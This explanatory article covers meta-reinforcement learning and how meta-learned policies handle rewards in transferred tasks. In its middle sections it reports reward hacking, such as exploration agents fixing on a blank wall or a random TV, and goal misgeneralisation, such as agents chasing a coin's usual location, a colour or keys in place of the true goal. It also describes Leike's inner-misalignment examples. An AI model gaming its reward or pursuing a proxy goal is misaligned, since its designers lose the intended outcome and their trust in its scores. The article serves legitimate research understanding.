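# Reward shaping and reward hacking when meta-learned reinforcement learning policies are transferred

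## What is a meta-learned policy, and where does reward enter it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase its total reward. This approach has produced programs that play Go and robots that walk over rough ground, but each new task takes a lot of practice. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) tries to reduce that practice by training over many related tasks to produce a procedure for learning a new task quickly. This procedure is called the meta-learned policy. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) points out that meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and that the resulting procedure may work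 less well on data unlike the data it was trained on.

Reward can cause two problems when a meta-learned policy is transferred. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up training, and a policy can sometimes collect them without doing the task. The new task may also have a reward function unlike any in training. Both problems depend on the role of reward in a meta-learned policy, which is larger than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

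### A robot and a hidden goal

A small robot has to reach a goal that it cannot see, somewhere in a flat square one unit on each side. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) used a task of this kind, and most of the vocabulary used here comes from it.

The *state* is the robot's position, given as two coordinates. The *action* is a velocity command, which Finn and colleagues capped at 0.1 in each coordinate. The *reward* is the number that follows each action, which in their version is minus the squared distance to the goal. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and its *weights* are its adjustable numbers. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 100 steps. The states, the actions, the reward function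 and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard formal description of a task.

The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode and counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, the goal is 0.5 away, and the robot moves straight towards it at 0.1 per step. Its rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04, −0.01 and 0, and its return is about −0.28. A robot that stands still receives −0.25 at each of the 100 steps, for a return of about −2.5. Reinforcement learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, so it favours moving to the goal over standing still.

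Minus the squared distance is a *dense* reward, which gives informative feedback at nearly every step. A *sparse* reward gives such feedback only on success or at rare events. An example is a reward of 1 for coming within 0.05 of the goal and 0 everywhere else. With this reward, the straight walk earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a robot that arrives ten steps later earns about 0.23. The dense reward also reveals much more about where the goal is. Each reading gives the distance to the goal, so three readings from points not on one line determine its position exactly. A zero from the sparse reward only rules out a disc that covers less than 1% of the square.

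The goal's position is not part of the state. Two tasks with goals in opposite corners differ only in their reward functions, so they look the same to the robot until it receives some reward.

### Two loops

An ordinary algorithm would learn each goal from scratch, which Beck and colleagues say could take hundreds of thousands of interactions for one task of this sort. Meta-RL instead draws its training tasks from a *task distribution*, p(M), which is a set of tasks and their probabilities. For the robot, it is a rule for placing the goal at random. Each draw starts a *trial*, a series of episodes in which the goal stays in the same place.

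Inside a trial the *inner loop* does the adapting: behaviour changes as experience of this one task accumulates. The *outer loop* works across trials. It changes the weights so that the inner loop does better on the next task. Beck and colleagues write the aim of the outer loop in a form equivalent to

J(θ) = E[ G_K + G_(K+1) + … + G_(H−1) ]

Here θ stands for everything the outer loop can change, G_i is the return of episode i, and the average E runs over tasks from p(M) and over the chance events within a trial. A trial has H episodes, and the returns of the first K do not count. With K = 0 the robot is scored while it searches, whereas K = 2 gives it two unscored episodes to look around, which makes riskier exploration worthwhile.

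At test time, the outer loop stops and only the inner loop runs on a newly drawn task. Because the objective averages only over p(M), it does not guarantee performance on an *out-of-distribution task*, one that meta-training could not have drawn, such as a goal outside the square.

### Four designs for the inner loop

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent neural network as the inner loop. At each step, the network takes in the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It then updates its hidden state, which serves as its memory, and outputs probabilities for the next action. The hidden state carries over between episodes, so a robot that found the goal in its first episode can walk straight there in its second. The hidden state resets when a new trial begins.

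The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except that it maximises reward over the whole trial rather than over a single episode. Searching early raises reward in later episodes, so this objective favours weights that make the network search first. *Fast* and *slow* in the paper's subtitle refer to the two timescales of learning. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the weights change only after a set number of episodes, while the hidden state adapts throughout them. The weights do not change at test time.

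Duan and colleagues tested whether a network with fixed weights can learn to solve multi-armed bandits, problems with a row of levers that each pay out 1 with some unknown probability. On new problems from the training distribution, with 10 levers and 100 pulls, the network collected 83.5 on average. Random pulling collected 49.9, and the Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is optimal in a closely related setting, collected 82.8. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. The same architecture matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall probably came from the outer loop's training and not from limits on what the network could represent.

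**MAML.** Finn and colleagues kept an ordinary network without a memory and let the weights do the adapting. Their method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting weights from which a little ordinary training goes a long way. One round of meta-training runs as follows:

1. Run the policy with the starting weights θ on a sampled task and record the rewards.
2. Estimate the gradient of the return, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest, and take one step: θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the length of the step.
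3. Run the policy again with the new weights θ′.
4. Do this for a batch of tasks, then change the starting weights θ in the direction that raises the returns earned in step 3.

The last step differentiates through the update in step 2, so MAML optimises performance after the update rather than the performance of θ itself. At test time, steps 1 and 2 run on the new task and change the weights. In the navigation experiment, Finn and colleagues meta-trained for performance after one update from 20 trajectories. Their policy received only its position as input, and reward affected it through the gradient.

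*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduces **PEARL**, an algorithm that uses one network to infer the task and another to perform it. PEARL describes a task by a short list of numbers, z, which the policy receives alongside the state. An encoder network turns each past transition (state, action, reward, next state) into a bell curve over the possible values of z and multiplies the curves together. The product narrows as transitions accumulate, so four curves of equal width give a product half as wide as one of them. During meta-training, the encoder learns a useful code for z from the errors of a network that predicts returns, so no designer has to specify what z means.

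In a new task, PEARL first draws z from a standard normal distribution, since it has no evidence yet, and acts for a whole episode as though that z were right. It then adds the episode to its record, recomputes the distribution and draws again. In effect, the robot guesses a goal, walks there, notes the reward and makes a better guess. This strategy, called *posterior sampling*, changes only the distribution over z and leaves the weights fixed.

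**VariBAD.** A policy that acts on one guess at a time can't account for how uncertain that guess is. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives the policy the whole distribution over a task variable m. At every step, a recurrent encoder takes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a spread for each component of m. The policy receives these together with the state.

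During meta-training, a third network, the decoder, is trained to predict the states and rewards of the entire trial from m, including those still to come. As a result, m tends to encode information that helps predict reward in places the robot has not visited. At test time, the robot uses no decoder and takes no gradient steps, and only its approximate belief over tasks adapts.

### Learning as a decision problem

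VariBAD approximates an ideal with an exact definition. Let τ_t be everything observed up to step t, and let R and T be the task's unknown reward and transition functions. The *belief* is the probability distribution over them, given the observations:

b_t = p(R, T | τ_t)

At the start, b₀ is the task distribution itself. A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* (BAMDP) treats the pair (s_t, b_t), position plus belief, as a single enlarged state, which Zintgraf and colleagues call a hyper-state. Its reward is the reward to expect under the belief:

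R⁺(s_t, b_t, a_t) = E[ R(s_t, a_t) ], with R drawn from b_t

Its transitions have two parts. The position changes as the belief predicts on average, and the belief changes by Bayes' rule once the new state and reward are in. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it maximises

J⁺(π) = E[ R⁺(s₀, b₀, a₀) + γR⁺(s₁, b₁, a₁) + … ]

over a fixed number of steps. In words, it earns the highest expected return, learning included, for a given task distribution. Apart from details of discounting, this is the meta-RL objective with K = 0, so RL² and VariBAD both aim at it.

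Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of four cells and gives a reward of 1. Entering a cell then has an expected reward of 1/4. If the reward is 0, the probability for each remaining cell rises to 1/3, and further zeros in new cells raise it to 1/2 and then to 1. A policy can use this evidence only if it receives rewards as input. On a larger grid, Zintgraf and colleagues compared strategies over six episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal strategy searched the candidate cells in order and, from the second episode, did as well as a policy given the goal's location. VariBAD reached that level by the third episode. Posterior sampling needed six, because each new guess sent the agent out from the start again, often over cells it had already checked.

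*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the BAMDP slightly differently, using the full history of states, actions and rewards where Zintgraf and colleagues use the belief. This loses no information, because the belief can be computed from the history and the prior. It also makes it easier to see that a reinforcement learning algorithm is a policy in the BAMDP, since it maps everything observed so far to a next action. Meta-RL then searches for a good policy in this larger problem.

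A Bayes-optimal policy may never find the best option. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar can eat where it hatched for a sure reward of 21, or give up 5 reward to inspect a bush that is richer in only 10% of cases. With a low enough discount factor, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never leaves, even in the 10% of cases where leaving would have earned more. The policy is optimal on average over the prior, so a different prior would make a different policy optimal. Exact solutions can be computed only for the smallest problems, so VariBAD learns an approximation.

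### Three roles of reward

A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning never receives its own reward. The learning algorithm uses reward to adjust the weights, and the finished network maps states to actions. Meta-RL is different because the reward function is part of what the policy has to discover. Beck and colleagues therefore include the last reward in what the agent observes at each step, and they note that other formulations of acting under partial information leave it out. Reward now has three roles:

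- **Training signal:** the number that the outer loop uses to change the weights.
- **Input:** the number that the inner loop uses while it adapts to a task.
- **Measure:** the number by which people judge the result.

The input role takes a different route in each design.

| Design | What adapts in a test task | Do weights change? | How test-time reward takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Hidden state | No | Enters the network at every step |
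| MAML | Weights | Yes | Sets the gradient step after a batch of episodes |
| PEARL | Distribution over z | No | Enters the encoder and alters the next draw of z |
| VariBAD | Belief over m | No | Enters the encoder at every step |

Unlike the other designs, MAML uses test-time reward to update its weights, so reward in the test task is a training signal in the ordinary sense. Multiplying every test reward by ten would make MAML's plain gradient step ten times as long in the same direction. The other designs would receive unfamiliar reward values as inputs, and their behavior would depend on how their fixed weights responded.

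Textbook presentations use one reward function for all three roles, which makes the distinction easy to miss, but in practice the roles are often separated. The mildest case is the free episodes in the meta-RL objective. The inner loop can learn from the rewards in those episodes, but they don't count in training or in the final score. A variant called E-RL² goes a little further. According to Beck and colleagues, it sets the rewards of the first K episodes to zero in the outer loop only. It does this because a dense reward can keep a policy pursuing small immediate gains when a longer search would earn more later.

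Other methods train on rewards that are only a means to better task performance. HyperX, which builds on VariBAD, rewards the policy during meta-training for reaching unfamiliar combinations of state and belief, and for visiting places where its predictions of the task are still poor. DREAM trains a separate exploration policy, which it rewards for improving an estimate of which task it faces. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that bonuses like those of HyperX change which policy is optimal, and that many encourage behaviour that should not occur at test time. HyperX addresses this by shrinking its bonuses to zero as training proceeds.

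Meta-training can also use a dense reward when the test reward is sparse. Rakelly and colleagues placed goals along a semicircle and, at test, gave reward only within a fixed radius of the goal. They explain that meta-training on this sparse reward is extremely difficult because it requires solving many sparse tasks from scratch, so they trained with a dense version instead. A reader therefore cannot tell from the test description alone which reward was used in training.

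In some applications, the policy does not receive reward as an input. For example, a robot can have sensors that measure its success in the laboratory, but these may be too expensive to install where the robot is deployed. Beck and colleagues describe inner loops for this situation that adapt without observing any reward. The outer loop still uses a reward to train them, and users can still evaluate them with one.

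### When the training reward is not the true reward

The *true reward*, R, expresses what the designer wants done. A good measure of performance would be identical to it, but a benchmark score may be only a stand-in. A *shaping reward*, F, is an extra reward that the designer adds to guide learning, so that training uses R + F. Such extras, which Lidayan and colleagues call pseudo-rewards, include simple bonuses, such as one for being near a goal, and novelty bonuses, which may depend on the whole history.

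Whether a reward term counts as shaping depends on what the designer wants. In a maze task, Duan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for each step. Before discounting, 25 steps cancel the reward for reaching the target. The step penalty is a shaping reward that encourages speed if the designer cares only about arrival, but it is part of the true reward if the designer also wants a fast robot.

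*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward used in training and the true reward. Shaping usually creates one, because a policy that is optimal for R + F is generally not optimal for R. The best-known exception is *potential-based shaping*, in which F is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one, γφ(s′) − φ(s), for some function φ. This form leaves the optimal policies in an MDP unchanged.

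*Reward hacking*, or gaming, is scoring highly on the reward as written at the expense of the true reward. Lidayan and colleagues recall two examples from work on exploration bonuses. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation correctly may stay in front of a blank wall, where it can predict everything it sees, while one rewarded for observations that are hard to predict may stay in front of a television that changes channels at random. Misspecification is a mismatch between two reward functions, whereas hacking is a behaviour, so one can occur without the other. HyperX's bonuses are a deliberate mismatch, but they do no lasting harm if the policy stops pursuing them once they have shrunk to zero.

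## Does a meta-learned policy pursue whatever reward it is given?

A meta-learned policy that takes reward as an input does not necessarily maximise that reward. In designs such as RL² and VariBAD, the weights stay fixed at test time, so a reward in a new task can only trigger responses the policy learned in training.

Those responses have two possible explanations. The network may have learned a general learning algorithm, which estimates the reward for each action and moves towards the better ones, whatever the amounts. Or it may have learned to infer which training task it faces and then carry out a response stored for that task. Both explanations predict fast adaptation on tasks from the training distribution, so success there cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the reward function is new.

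### The Bayesian account

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave the inference account a mathematical form. Let θ stand for a task and P(θ) for the probability that meta-training draws it. The network never observes θ. It only receives a sequence of observations x₁, x₂ and so on, and the best prediction of the next one is

P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) · P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

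where x_<t means everything before step t. Each training task makes its own prediction, and each prediction counts in proportion to how probable that task is, given the evidence so far. Nobody has to program this formula into the network. Among all the training sequences that begin in a certain way, the continuations occur with exactly these frequencies, so a network that reduces its average prediction error moves towards the formula. Ortega and colleagues call this *amortised* inference, because the costly calculation takes place in advance, during training.

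The same reasoning applies to decisions. If a network learns the expected return of each action given the history, and training fully succeeds, its policy is Bayes-optimal for the task distribution. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the two conditions for prediction: the network must be able to represent the solution, and training must converge to it.

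The account also implies a limit. Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplication:

P(θ | x_≤t) ∝ P(x_t | θ, x_<t) · P(θ | x_<t)

If a task starts with probability zero, no evidence can raise it, so Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is one that training could have drawn. Under that assumption, they bound how much the mixture loses over a whole sequence compared with a predictor that was told the true task. In bits, the loss is at most log₂(1/P(θ)), which is 1 bit for a task with probability 1/2 and about 20 bits for a task with probability one in a million. There is no bound for a task with probability zero.

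In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this account on problems small enough to have known solutions. They trained ten recurrent networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all 20 steps long. Over 500 episodes per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayes-optimal solution.

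Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal agents. They trained another network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent could substitute for the trained network almost perfectly, but substituting in the other direction was less accurate. They attribute this difference to details, such as the order of past observations, that the trained networks keep and the optimal solution discards. The internal evidence is weaker for bandits, where even untrained networks did well on the state comparison.

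These results hold for tasks drawn from the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour on inputs that never occurred in training depends on how it generalises, and they single out sequences longer than those used in training. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks trained on 20 steps still performed well at 30. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), however, every model performed worse as sequences grew beyond the training length.

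### A bandit with changed payouts

A small constructed example shows what the limit can cost. Suppose every training task has two arms and ten pulls. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9, the other pays 1 with probability 0.1, and a coin toss decides which is which. Before the first pull, the belief that A is the good arm is 0.5. A win on A raises it to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

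A win on arm A raises the probability that A is the good arm, and a loss on arm B raises it by the same amount. Both arms are equally informative, so the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the arm that is more likely to be good. It needs only one running score: wins on A plus losses on B, minus losses on A and wins on B. The score does not include payout size because every win in training pays 1.

At test, arm A still gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but arm B now gives 5 with probability 0.5. The average reward per pull is 0.9 for A and 2.5 for B. Suppose the policy starts with A and wins. Its belief in A is 0.9, so it stays. Staying for all nine remaining pulls loses an average of 9 × (2.5 − 0.9) = 14.4 compared with pulling B each time. The policy will try B only if losses on A cancel its earlier wins. If a coin toss settles ties, it never pulls B in about 94% of such runs, so it never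 receives the reward of 5 that would reveal its mistake.

Comparing this policy with one that already knows the payouts is reasonable, because a little exploration would recover most of the difference. Over the nine pulls, staying on A earns 8.1 and pulling B throughout earns 22.5. A learner that tries B twice, and keeps pulling it if either pull pays, earns 19.7 on average.

Starting with B does not reliably help. Half the time, the first pull of B gives a reward of 0, and the belief in A rises to 0.9. The other half, it gives a reward of 5, which has zero probability in both training tasks, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the updated belief is undefined. The network still produces an action, but which one depends on how its weights happen to respond to an input of 5. If it treats the 5 as an ordinary win, it will switch back to A after two subsequent zeros in a row.

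The network's policy in this example is optimal for its training distribution, so the network has no defect. Suppose instead that one training task in ten had the changed rewards, with A and B equally likely to be the arm that gives 5. After a first win on A, pulling B once would reduce expected immediate reward by about 0.44. The chance of discovering a 5 would add about 0.58 in expected reward over the next eight pulls, so testing B once would increase the expected total.

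### What adaptation reveals about the mechanism

In a bandit with hidden payouts, the best policy has to depend on past rewards, because nothing else distinguishes a good arm from a bad one. A training algorithm that works will find a policy close to the best one, so the trained policy will respond to rewards while its weights stay fixed, much as a Pong-playing program responds to the position of the ball. Some readers took early meta-RL results as a sign that a neural network had spontaneously built a second learning algorithm inside itself, but this basic reinforcement learning theory makes the results much less surprising.

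If this argument is right, adaptation alone is very weak evidence about how the network works internally, because memorised responses and a general search procedure could produce the same behaviour on the training tasks.

Evidence from inside the network answers this objection better than the fact that experienced machine learning researchers still presented the learned procedure as a notable finding. That fact shows what they expected, but not how the network works. A rule such as "repeat whatever was rewarded last" needs almost no memory, and some trained networks store much more than that. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases, then plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid resembling the one that theory predicts, in which each point stands for a number of heads and a number of tails, so heads-then-tails and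 tails-then-heads lead to the same point. This network was counting evidence, which supports the Bayesian account over a crude rule of thumb, but does not suggest that the network could handle a task from outside its training distribution.

The two timescales of meta-RL also explain why policies learn through memory within a task. The outer loop changes the weights too slowly to follow the evidence from a single task, so whenever good actions depend on that evidence, training favours networks that keep track of it in memory.

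The two accounts become harder to tell apart as the training tasks become more varied. With the two training tasks above, the policy needs only one running score. If each arm could have any probability of paying, the policy would need to count wins and losses for each arm. If the payouts varied as well, it would have to keep track of amounts, and its behaviour would approach that of an algorithm that estimates each arm's average reward from scratch. So how general a policy is depends on the range of rewards it can handle, which only tests with changed rewards can measure.

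### Algorithm Distillation and the Dark Room

A well-known claim that a network had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm comes from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). *In-context* means that the network adapts through the history in its input while its weights stay fixed. The method has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and save its whole learning history, from early failures to later success.
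2. Train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next action in these histories.
3. Give the transformer a new task and let it act on its own predictions.

If the transformer improves over successive episodes, it may have absorbed the process of learning as well as the finished behaviour.

One of the test environments was the Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts each episode in the centre, observes only its own position and has 20 steps. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. After training on 2,000 learning histories, the transformer improved in context on new goals. It matched the final performance of RL² in the Dark Room and a related environment, and came within 13% of RL² in Watermaze, a navigation task with image observations.

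An agent would also succeed in the Dark Room with a much simpler rule, returning to the last rewarded position if there is one and wandering if there isn't. This works because the agent is rewarded only at the goal, so one reward in the history is enough to locate it. The rule requires no planning, value estimates or balance between exploring and exploiting. The training and test tasks also differ only in which of 81 cells holds the goal, so the test tasks are new only in a narrow sense.

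In one of the paper's comparisons, a transformer trained only on expert demonstrations did not improve at test. The paper attributes this to the test requiring exploration, which experts never needed to show. The simple rule can also explain the result, although the result at first seems to count against it. Expert episodes nearly always end in success, so their rewards carry little information, and a network trained on them has no opportunity to learn what to do after a failure.

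Defenders of the result argue that the interesting question is how well a transformer can learn in context after training for that purpose, which a narrow first experiment can't settle. Some genuine distillation may have occurred alongside the simple rule. They also point out that Watermaze is larger and uses images, so finding the way back to a rewarded place is harder there. Neither point shows that the transformer could handle a different kind of task. Success on a task with keys and locked boxes, after training only on the Dark Room, would be much stronger evidence.

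The simple rule would also fail if the rewards changed. In a room where one cell gives a reward of 1 and another gives 5, an agent following the rule would return to whichever it found last. If a cell gave a reward of −1, an agent that had learned to return to any cell with a nonzero reward would keep going back to it. A policy trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 could learn either version of the rule without earning less reward in training.

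Later work still uses this kind of test. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses a 10 × 10 dark room, trains on 80 of the 100 possible goals and tests on the other 20, with a reward of 1 at the goal as before. *Vintix* (2025) notes that most meta-RL experiments stay within a single domain of tasks, but *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports strong out-of-distribution generalisation in work since Algorithm Distillation. How far such results apply to new reward functions depends on whether the layout, the dynamics or the goal changed between training and test.

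*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) makes a larger change by training a language model on one set of games, including Minesweeper, Blackjack and Wordle, and testing it on others, including Mastermind and a maze. The rules and best strategies differ considerably, so no stored sequence of moves would carry over. However, in both Wordle and Mastermind the player has to find a hidden sequence using feedback on each guess. Training also maximises a normalised reward, which puts the scores of different games on a common scale. This is sensible, but it removes the kind of change that made the policy fail in the bandit example.

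*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) meta-trains on a set of reward functions while also training, without any reward, a model that helps infer the task at test time. This could make adaptation depend less on the particular reward functions in the training set.

### AdA and a much wider range of tasks

The best evidence that meta-learned policies do more than apply simple rules comes from AdA, an agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). The DeepMind team trained AdA in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, a rule may replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come close together. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has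 to discover them by trial and error.

The team drew training tasks from a pool of 25 billion and selected those near the limit of what AdA could do. It then tested AdA on 1,000 tasks outside the training set. On over 80% of these, AdA scored higher on its last attempt when it was allowed more attempts. AdA trained with at most six attempts per task, but the tests allowed up to 13. On another 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

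In one of the hand-designed tasks, AdA first tried different combinations of objects, some of which led to dead ends. After finding one that worked, it gathered the right objects more efficiently in later attempts. Returning to the last rewarded position would not be enough for this task, which requires something much closer to a general learning procedure than the Dark Room does.

AdA's results do not show that it would pursue whatever reward it received. The tasks vary widely in how the world works, but AdA receives an encoded description of the goal along with its observations, so it does not need to infer the goal from rewards. In every task, it receives reward if and only if it satisfies the stated goal. The team's evaluation was not designed to test whether AdA follows the description or the reward when the two disagree.

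AdA's results also depend on the range of its training tasks. The 1,000 test tasks were new but came from the same distribution as the training tasks. AdA scored higher when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, and the gain was greater for the larger network. AdA failed one hand-designed task that people solved, which required using one object as a tool to move another. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. This failure is expected under the Bayesian account, because a policy gains very little in training from preparing for tasks that almost never occur.

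### When there is no reward at test

In the cases so far, the policy received rewards in the new task, even if it responded to them badly. In his essay *What is inner alignment?*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike considers a harder case, in which an RL² policy has to adapt from observations alone, like the robot that has no sensors to measure its success. To do well, the policy must learn which observations go with high reward. In effect, its weights encode its own version of the reward function, which designers cannot easily inspect.

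Leike's toy example is a bandit in which each pull returns a list of numbers, o, and no reward. The training reward is r = f(o) for some fixed function f, which the network has to approximate. At test time, f stays the same but the typical values of o change, and the approximation may be poor for the new values. Leike calls the result *inner misalignment*, in which the reward function the policy represents no longer matches the one the designer wants.

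Suppose each pull returns two numbers that are always equal in training, and the true reward is the first. A policy that relies on the second number earns as much in training as one that relies on the first. At test, arm A returns (1, 0) and arm B returns (0, 1), so the policy that relies on the second number chooses B and earns nothing. Because it receives no reward, it cannot discover the mistake, however many times it pulls.

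The policy itself may also cause the change in tasks. Leike imagines a program that plays board games with people and uses abusive language. Some players leave, and those who remain invent different kinds of games, whose winning conditions the program misidentifies. He proposes detecting such changes and retraining the policy on the new tasks. This works only if the designers have a reward function they trust on those tasks.

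### Goal misgeneralisation

Experiments have shown that a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent stops acting sensibly. Goal misgeneralisation requires a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it at test. They expect networks to favour proxies that are simpler or denser than the true goal.

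In their clearest example, an agent was trained in mazes with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old goal. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Leike's essay describes the experiment with different objects (a yellow gem in training, then a yellow star and a red gem), but the preference for colour is the same.

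It is debatable whether this choice was a mistake. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fitted the training reward equally well, and the agent could not know which the designers meant. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up, adds two details that affect how to read the figure. The line and the gem were slightly different shades of yellow. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so some visits to an object are accidental.

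In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The coin still had some effect on its behaviour, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

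The third example matters for shaping because the agent had to complete an intermediate step. It needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. Training environments had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test environments had twice as many keys as chests. At test, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which lowered its discounted return. It behaved as though keys were valuable in themselves, even though nobody had added a reward for collecting them.

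More varied training reduced the problem, but how much variation was needed depended on the environment. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the goal was always near the upper right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to make the goal region quite large before the agent stopped using location as a proxy. *CoinRun* (2023) takes another approach and reports that an agent generalised correctly when it continued to learn in the test levels without reward information.

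Langosco and colleagues' agents were not meta-learned. They had no memory and did not receive reward as an input, so they were closer to Leike's case than to RL². A meta-learned policy in the same maze could reach the yellow gem, receive no reward and try the red line in the next episode. Whether it would do so depends on its training tasks. If the rewarded object had varied in colour and shape across tasks, getting no reward at the gem would be evidence that the line was rewarded. If every training task had rewarded the yellow line, getting no reward at a yellow goal would be as far outside the policy's training as a payout of 5 was in the bandit, and its next move would depend on how the network generalised.

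## How much is lost when test rewards fall outside the training tasks, and what recovers it?

A meta-learned policy with fixed weights may respond badly to rewards that its training tasks could not have produced. Since 2020, several groups have measured the drop in performance, mostly with simulated robots. They meta-train a policy on one range of tasks, test it on another, and compare ways to reverse the drop.

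These experiments usually change less than the bandit with new payouts did. A common test uses the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robot must run at a target velocity v\*, and most of its reward at each step is −|v − v\*|. At test, the formula is the same but the target lies outside the training range. Other tests use the ant, a four-legged robot, and change its goal or its direction of travel. All of these tests change only the reward, since the robot's body and surroundings stay the same. A change of dynamics alters how the robot moves, for example by reversing one of its joints.

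A dense reward reveals the new target almost immediately. If the cheetah runs at 2 metres per second and receives −1, the target must be 1 or 3 metres per second, and a small change of speed shows which. A policy that still fails has therefore received the information it needs. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) gives two reasons for such failures. The part of the network that summarises experience may misrepresent an unfamiliar task. Even if the summary is accurate, the part that chooses actions has never been trained on one like it.

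### How large is the loss?

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured the loss with a *consistency score*:

c = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

R_adapted is the return of the meta-learned policy after it adapts to the test task. R_untrained is the return of the same kind of network with its initial weights, and R_scratch is its return after ordinary training on the test task alone. If the untrained network earns −100 and training from scratch brings it to −20, an adapted policy that earns −36 has recovered 64 of the 80 points, so it scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the policy does no better than an untrained network, and a negative score means it does worse.

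Xiong and colleagues tested RL², VariBAD and MAML on five kinds of change. In the navigation tasks, the robot starts at the centre of a circle and the goal lies on the edge. Training goals came from one quarter of the circle and test goals from another. The cheetah trained on one of six velocity ranges between −3 and 3 (negative means running backwards) and was tested on the others. Another test replaced the target velocity with a reward for running as far as possible in a given direction, which changes the form of the reward as well as its target. The last test swapped the cheetah and the ant, which changed the dynamics, the observations and the available actions.

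The table gives average scores over all pairs in which the training and test ranges differ. "Fixed" means that the policy adapts only through its memory, as its designers intended. "Updated" means that ordinary training continues to change all the policy's weights in the test task.

| Test | What changes | RL², fixed | VariBAD, fixed | MAML | RL², updated | VariBAD, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
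| Navigation, dense reward | Reward | −0.49 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Navigation, sparse reward | Reward | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Cheetah, new velocity | Reward | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Cheetah, velocity to direction | Reward | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Cheetah to ant, and ant to cheetah | Dynamics, observations, actions | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

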